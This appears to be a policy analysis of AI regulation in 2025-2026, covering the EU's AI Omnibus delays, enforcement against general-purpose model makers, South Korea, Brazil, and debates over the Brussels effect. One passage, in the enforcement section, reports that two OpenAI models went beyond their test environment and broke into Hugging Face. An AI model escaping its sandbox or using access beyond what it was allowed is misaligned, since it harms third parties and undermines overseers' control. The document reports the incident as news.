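In its proposal, the Commission called the amendments "technical in nature". It said they would save between €297 million and €433 million without changing which systems were covered or the substantive requirements. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth comparing.

This is mostly true for the listed uses. The law does not change the list, and from December 2027 the maker of hiring software will face much the same duties as before. The Commission was also right that the system was not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for market surveillance.

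The claim about policy options is much weaker. The Parliament and the Council adopted an alternative to the Commission's timetable. Postponing protections to spare firms costs is also a policy choice, which an impact assessment could have examined. The final law does change which systems are covered, because negotiators added the machinery exemption and the narrower definition of a safety component.

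Nine civil-society groups, including Access Now and Amnesty International, called the law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They urged the Parliament to reject it. More than 133 organisations and experts had earlier asked the Commission not to reopen the Act, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

Their best argument concerns products that reach the market before the new dates. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay gives firms 16 more months to qualify for that exemption in the listed uses, and selling one unit in time exempts the whole model. A firm that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. Among the exempted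 systems, only those meant for public authorities must eventually comply, by August 2030. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on what regulators treat as a significant change, since few firms leave their software unchanged for long.

EDRi also makes a good argument about the database. Makers who conclude that their product is not high-risk, although it serves a listed use, must still register it. However, they no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell it. Regulators can ask for the maker's assessment, but researchers and the people affected cannot.

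The groups' case on machinery is more mixed. They fear that machinery law, which deals with physical safety, will miss problems such as bias and the surveillance of workers. However, the Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect those in the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the rules for other products start. The Act also separately lists AI that monitors or evaluates workers, so it probably still covers such AI even when it runs on a factory machine. But the exemption does set a precedent, and EDRi expects other industries to ask for the same.

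BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) and ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) both criticised the final law but noted that negotiators had blocked the most harmful changes. One was the plan to end registration for systems that makers judge not to be high-risk, which Lewis Silkin lists among the failed proposals. The delay and the thinner database can fairly be called deregulation, but the word fits the law as a whole less well, because the law also bans more uses of AI and gives the Commission more power to enforce the Act.

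Much of that power goes to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act. It now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, make the company's promises legally binding, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies.

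### Enforcement against model makers begins on time

The Omnibus did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also demand documents, test a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. The duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake also began to apply on 2 August.

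The AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It was already under pressure to act. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules.

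The companies that asked for a 24-month pause in 2025 got 16 months for the listed uses and no delay for general-purpose models. Developers of large models face more enforcement in the EU than they did before the Omnibus, and makers of hiring tools have more time before their main duties begin.

### South Korea: a law in force without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. It planned to use that time to advise companies, and to investigate them only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

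Companies complained mainly about the definition of high-impact AI, because they found it hard to tell when a system in a listed area could "significantly" affect people. Hiring software clearly falls within a listed area, for example, but it is less clear whether it counts as high-impact if it only suggests the order in which a recruiter reads applications. A company can ask the ministry for a ruling, but a small firm may not want to draw the ministry's attention.

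Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mostly added measures to promote AI, including its purchase by public bodies. The ministry's restraint in enforcing the Act matters less than it would in the EU, because the Act's fines are small and apply to few breaches. But because of that restraint, the Act's first year provides almost no evidence of how strictly South Korea will enforce it.

### Brazil: a bill waiting for its second chamber

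Brazil's bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. The Chamber set up a special committee, which held public hearings over the following months with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In December 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government supported the effort with a companion bill that would set up the system of regulators. Under the constitution, only the president can propose such a system.

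In mid-2026 the Chamber's leaders postponed the vote until after the October elections, and the bill was still pending in December. If the deputies change the text, it must go back to the Senate.

The bill is less likely to lapse than Canada's AIDA was. Prorogation ended AIDA automatically, but the Chamber's rules carry Senate bills over to the next legislature, which begins in February 2027. The new deputies could still leave the bill untouched for years, and Brazilian firms have no duties under it until the deputies vote.

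### New general laws elsewhere

At least four other governments enacted general AI laws in 2025, and three of those laws bind firms. Italy's law, passed in September, supplements the EU's Act. Among other things, it requires employers to disclose their use of AI to workers and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. Kazakhstan's law, signed in November, bans some uses of AI and requires labels on AI-generated content, and a separate code sets the fines. Vietnam's law, passed in December and in force since March 2026, is risk-based like the EU's and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Taiwan's law, also passed in December, sets out principles and requires ministries to develop rules, but has no penalties for companies.

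## What commentators say drove the change

Commentators offer six main explanations for the move away from general AI laws. *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* (Loring and Ramsden, 2026), a note from the American law firm Jones Walker, calls the pattern "too consistent across jurisdictions to be coincidental". But governments can make similar choices for different reasons. Dates help rule out some explanations, because an event cannot have caused an earlier decision.

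| Date | Possible cause | Decision on AI law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi reports on the EU's competitiveness | |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US election; EU leaders call for simpler rules | |
| December 2024 | | South Korea's parliament passes its Act; Brazil's Senate passes its bill |
| 6 January 2025 | Canada's prime minister has Parliament prorogued | AIDA lapses |
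| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks in Paris | The Commission plans to withdraw the AI Liability Directive |
| May 2025 | | Japan passes a law without penalties |
| July 2025 | European executives ask for a two-year pause | The Commission refuses |
| November 2025 | EU standards are late | The Commission proposes a delay; India advises against a separate law |
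| May 2026 | | EU negotiators agree on the delay; Colorado replaces its law |

### Fear of falling behind economically

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his report that the technology sector largely explained the EU's productivity gap with the United States. Csernatoni (2025) repeats his main figures in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe. Since 2017, 73% of foundational AI models had come from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023, the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States.

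Draghi put much of the blame on inconsistent and restrictive regulation. He also suggested pausing the AI Act until the threats from AI were clearer, according to *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, an article from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Green party. In November 2024, EU leaders called for simpler rules, and in January 2025 the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, a plan to carry out his recommendations.

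Draghi's report came out before Trump's 2024 election, so the EU's push for simpler rules did not begin as a response to his government.

Csernatoni disputes Draghi's diagnosis, arguing that fragmented markets, a shortage of investors willing to take risks and dependence on foreign cloud companies hold Europe back far more than regulation does. The AI Act itself cannot have caused the gap that Draghi measured, because it had entered into force only a month before his report and did not yet impose any duties. But a government may loosen its rules because investors believe the rules are costly, even if the investors are wrong. Csernatoni accepts that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters investors "whether justified or not".

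The economic explanation also fits Canada after April 2025, when its new AI minister put adoption and growth ahead of regulation. It fits Japan and South Korea less well, because both governments wanted to catch up in AI and still passed general laws, which promote the industry. Fear of falling behind therefore better explains why governments wanted light duties than why some rejected a general law.

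### American pressure and the race with China

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned Europe against "excessive regulation" of AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) points out that the United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China and every EU member state supported. Later that month, Trump signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of tariffs in response to foreign fines on American companies. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) cites the memorandum as a sign that Washington wanted to push back against EU regulation.

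American critics of the EU AI Act object to its effects on both trade and the rivalry with China. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act's costs fall mainly on American companies, because they are the leading suppliers of AI to the EU, and that these costs could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China.

Europe had reason to take such complaints seriously. The EU used to influence technology companies through the size of its market, but *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that the EU's dependence on foreign technology has become a weakness. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, according to Csernatoni.

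EU officials deny that any foreign government influenced the Digital Omnibus. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reportedly said that EU digital rules were non-negotiable in trade talks (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*). Officials would probably deny giving in to pressure even if they had, so the EU's actions are better evidence. The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, five months after Vance's speech. The Omnibus then delayed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, although American companies make most of the leading models and would have gained most from delaying those rules. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

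American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act. Crum thinks it did, along with similar demands from European companies and politicians. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, for example, asked for a pause in the provisions that did not yet apply.

Outside the EU, the threat from Washington does not explain the lapse of Canada's bill, which came two weeks before Trump took office. It better explains Canada's later decision not to revive the bill and Britain's refusal to legislate on frontier AI, since ministers in both countries argued against acting alone. But they could have argued this without a US threat, because a smaller country may avoid strict rules simply because its larger partners have none.

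China itself put off a general law. Its State Council dropped a draft AI law from its legislative plan in May 2025, according to the timeline in Patel's *AI Governance in 2025*, a newsletter for corporate AI governance managers. But binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect there in September, so competition with the United States did not stop China from regulating particular uses of AI.

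### Industry lobbying

Companies lobbied on the AI Act long before 2025. Csernatoni describes how technology firms, other industries and member states won exceptions while the EU was negotiating the text. Governments had their own interests, and a group led by France was mainly responsible for changes such as the national security exemption.

Attention then moved to the code of practice, which shows makers of general-purpose models how to comply. According to The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act*, some business leaders wanted the required summaries of training data to contain little detail, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI and Google applied to join the groups writing the code. Csernatoni also cites a 2025 analysis by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which accused a few large companies of dictating the guidelines in private.

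Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung reports that large technology companies lobbied heavily for the Omnibus. Lobbying mattered in Brussels, but the executives who had asked for a two-year pause got only part of it. The US Senate also rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that Microsoft and Meta supported.

Companies also differed in what they wanted. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", pointed out in an opinion article summarised by the Future of Life Institute that Meta sought the Trump administration's support against EU rules while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the code of practice.

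Lobbying alone also does not easily explain the timing. Companies were already lobbying between 2021 and 2024, when the EU passed its Act. Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, reports that industry weakened some of the high-risk provisions in Brazil's bill, yet the Senate approved it. If lobbying succeeded more often in 2025, something else had probably made governments more receptive. In the EU, economic worries may have done so. The evidence on lobbying comes mostly from Brussels and Washington, and it does not explain the choices of Japan or India.

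### Laws written before their standards and regulators existed

Loring and Ramsden mention competition and American pressure, but they mainly argue that legislators passed the first general AI laws before the means to apply them existed. Companies cannot assess the impact of thousands of systems consistently without agreed standards, and most regulators had not yet built a way to enforce duties on algorithmic discrimination. Risk categories also needed clearer definitions than the drafters could supply in advance.

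The EU is the best example, since its harmonised standards and many of its national authorities were not ready in time. These delays are a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but they don't justify the Omnibus narrowing the definition of a safety component or reducing the information published about systems that their makers consider low-risk.

South Korea fits in part, since companies there found the definition of high-impact AI unclear.

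Colorado is a harder case than Loring and Ramsden suggest. They note that its 2024 law gave legal protection to companies that followed the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Colorado companies therefore had a standard to work from. The causes they list for the rewrite are mostly about cost and competition: the burden on small businesses and school districts, the fear that companies would leave the state, and the lack of a matching federal policy.

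Late standards cannot explain India's choice, because India had no general AI law that depended on them. They also cannot explain Trump's revocation of Biden's order.

### The design of the EU's Act

Bologa's article for CEPA asks why so few countries copied the EU. She gives three reasons, drawing partly on other scholars.

Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin argues that the EU's AI Act is complex and hard for a foreign legislature to adopt because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. Bologa also thinks the EU moved too early, before international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process had settled on common rules, a point she credits to Marco Almada and Anca Radu. The Act also makes companies pay for checks and documents before they sell anything, whereas Britain and Japan let them release a product and watch for problems.

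Almada, summarizing his work with Radu, argues instead that the EU's Act is not necessarily stricter than the laws other countries might pass, because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. A company that complied with the Act could therefore still break the law elsewhere, so it would have less reason to adopt the EU's rules worldwide. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal experts to run a system like the EU's.

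Bologa overstates the cost when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors before launch. Makers of most systems in the listed areas, including hiring software, can assess their own products. They still have to produce the documentation, which is expensive for a small company.

South Korea's Act supports Bologa's general point, since it takes its language of risk from the EU but omits compulsory checks before sale. Switzerland also chose targeted changes to its existing laws. But Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill after the EU finished its text, and Vietnam passed a risk-based law a year later. Bologa herself notes that Peru has two AI laws modelled on the EU's, although analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Canada's 2023 amendments moved its bill closer to the EU's design, and Bologa still counted the bill as a possible follower of the EU after it lapsed.

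### Domestic events

The prorogation that ended Canada's bill had nothing to do with AI, though the bill's slow progress had left it vulnerable. Mark Carney's government then chose to bring back only the privacy part of the package, so prorogation does not explain why the rest was not revived.

The October 2026 elections delayed Brazil's bill but did not end it. The 2024 election mattered much more in the United States, because Biden's policy rested on an executive order that his successor could revoke.

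This kind of explanation does not fit South Korea, where parliament passed the AI Basic Act despite the crisis over martial law.

### The case that there was no general retreat

None of the six explanations covers every country, perhaps because there was no single trend to explain. Patel writes that the EU's law "remains an outlier". In his view, no other AI law matches its breadth, strictness and enforcement powers, and most large economies never planned one like it. Britain and India, for instance, had no general AI law to give up.

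Patel also lists narrower binding laws that passed in 2025. California and New York both passed laws for developers of frontier models. Loring and Ramsden similarly point out that older American laws on credit, housing and employment still apply when a company uses AI to make the decision. They expect regulators and courts to keep extending such rules.

India's guidelines might be an early step towards a law. Governments usually begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy before they legislate, according to the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023), which the privacy professionals' association IAPP updated in October 2026.

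Patel is right that few countries had a strict general law to abandon. But lawyers and officials had expected a trend because of bills as well as laws, and some of those bills failed. Canada dropped binding duties its government had drafted, and Colorado repealed duties it had enacted. The idea of an early stage also does not fit Canada, which had adopted a national AI strategy in 2017.

Crum explains the spread of AI rules differently, as experimentalist governance. In this theory, each government tries its own approach to a problem that nobody fully understands, watches how the others get on, and copies what seems to work, without any one government setting the rules for the rest. He thinks the theory suits AI because AI's risks are so uncertain. The Act also leaves much to standards and codes that others must write later. On this account, South Korea's selective borrowing and the EU's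 decision to revise its own law are both normal.

The theory describes the mixed record well, but it is hard to test. Crum allows that countries may converge on policies that work or may continue to differ, so almost any outcome would fit the theory. The theory also assumes that governments mainly learn from one another, so it does little to account for the effect of tariff threats.

### Whether EU rules still spread through companies

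The Brussels effect can work through companies even if governments do not copy the law. Almada sets out Bradford's five conditions for this:

- The EU's market must be too valuable to leave.
- The EU must be able to design and enforce its rules.
- Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere.
- Regulation must not greatly reduce demand for the product.
- Companies must find it impractical to sell a separate version in the EU.

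The last condition is the weakest for AI applications. Crum argues that a company can easily adapt the AI in a car or a medical device for each market, but not an online platform that connects users around the world. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* had forecast a limited Brussels effect. For example, a maker of hiring software could write the documents and notices that the EU requires for its European customers only. A separate version makes less sense for a large general-purpose model because training one costs a lot.

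Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, also sees a political obstacle to the Brussels effect. Many governments now want domestic companies to build AI models trained on local languages, which gives them a reason to write their own rules. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argues that EU rules have spread more through economic and political leverage than through shared values. If so, Europe's dependence on foreign technology could weaken the effect.

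Bradford replies that Trump cannot exempt American companies from foreign law. They must follow the EU's rules to sell in the EU, and many will find it too expensive to keep separate policies for different markets. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with the state's requirements.

The broadest data come from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of what 2,972 companies publish about their use of AI. Only 13% say they align their strategy with a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cite the EU's Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of this group, the largest share of any country.

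Together, these percentages imply that only about 205 companies cite the Act, and that about 96 of those, or roughly 3% of the sample, are outside the EU. The sample is not random, because investors who support the project can nominate companies for it. This was the project's first year, so the data cannot show whether the Act's influence is growing. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

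It is also unclear how many of these companies had a choice. The introduction to Hajdari's article says that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the article later explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing these two situations. An American company that follows the Act for its European customers is obeying a law that applies to it. The EU's standard has spread only if the company also gives customers elsewhere the same protections.

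It is also easier for companies to cite a law than to follow it. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* uses the same data to argue that the effect has revived, but concedes that "Influence is not the same as impact". Only 12.4% of companies in the whole sample report a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems.

### Why a record number of policies does not mean stricter rules

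Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker, counted a record 507 AI policy developments in 2026 up to 22 October. This is good evidence that governments did not lose interest in AI policy, but the count can include actions that loosen rules as well as ones that tighten them.

The project's monthly summaries show how varied the actions are. The September 2026 *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists an Italian decree on liability under the AI Act, a statement by G20 ministers, and a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose previous version was not binding. The August edition (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) includes the start of the EU's transparency rules, which legislators had adopted two years earlier. Old laws can therefore add to the number of new developments as their duties begin to apply.

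*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that people use the term "AI regulation" for drastically different efforts. It still describes a general shift from soft law to hard law, although Japan and India alone would suggest the opposite. Testing that claim would require counting binding rules separately from guidelines, and new duties separately from repeals. A simple total could count the EU's adoption of its high-risk duties and its later decision to postpone them as one development each.
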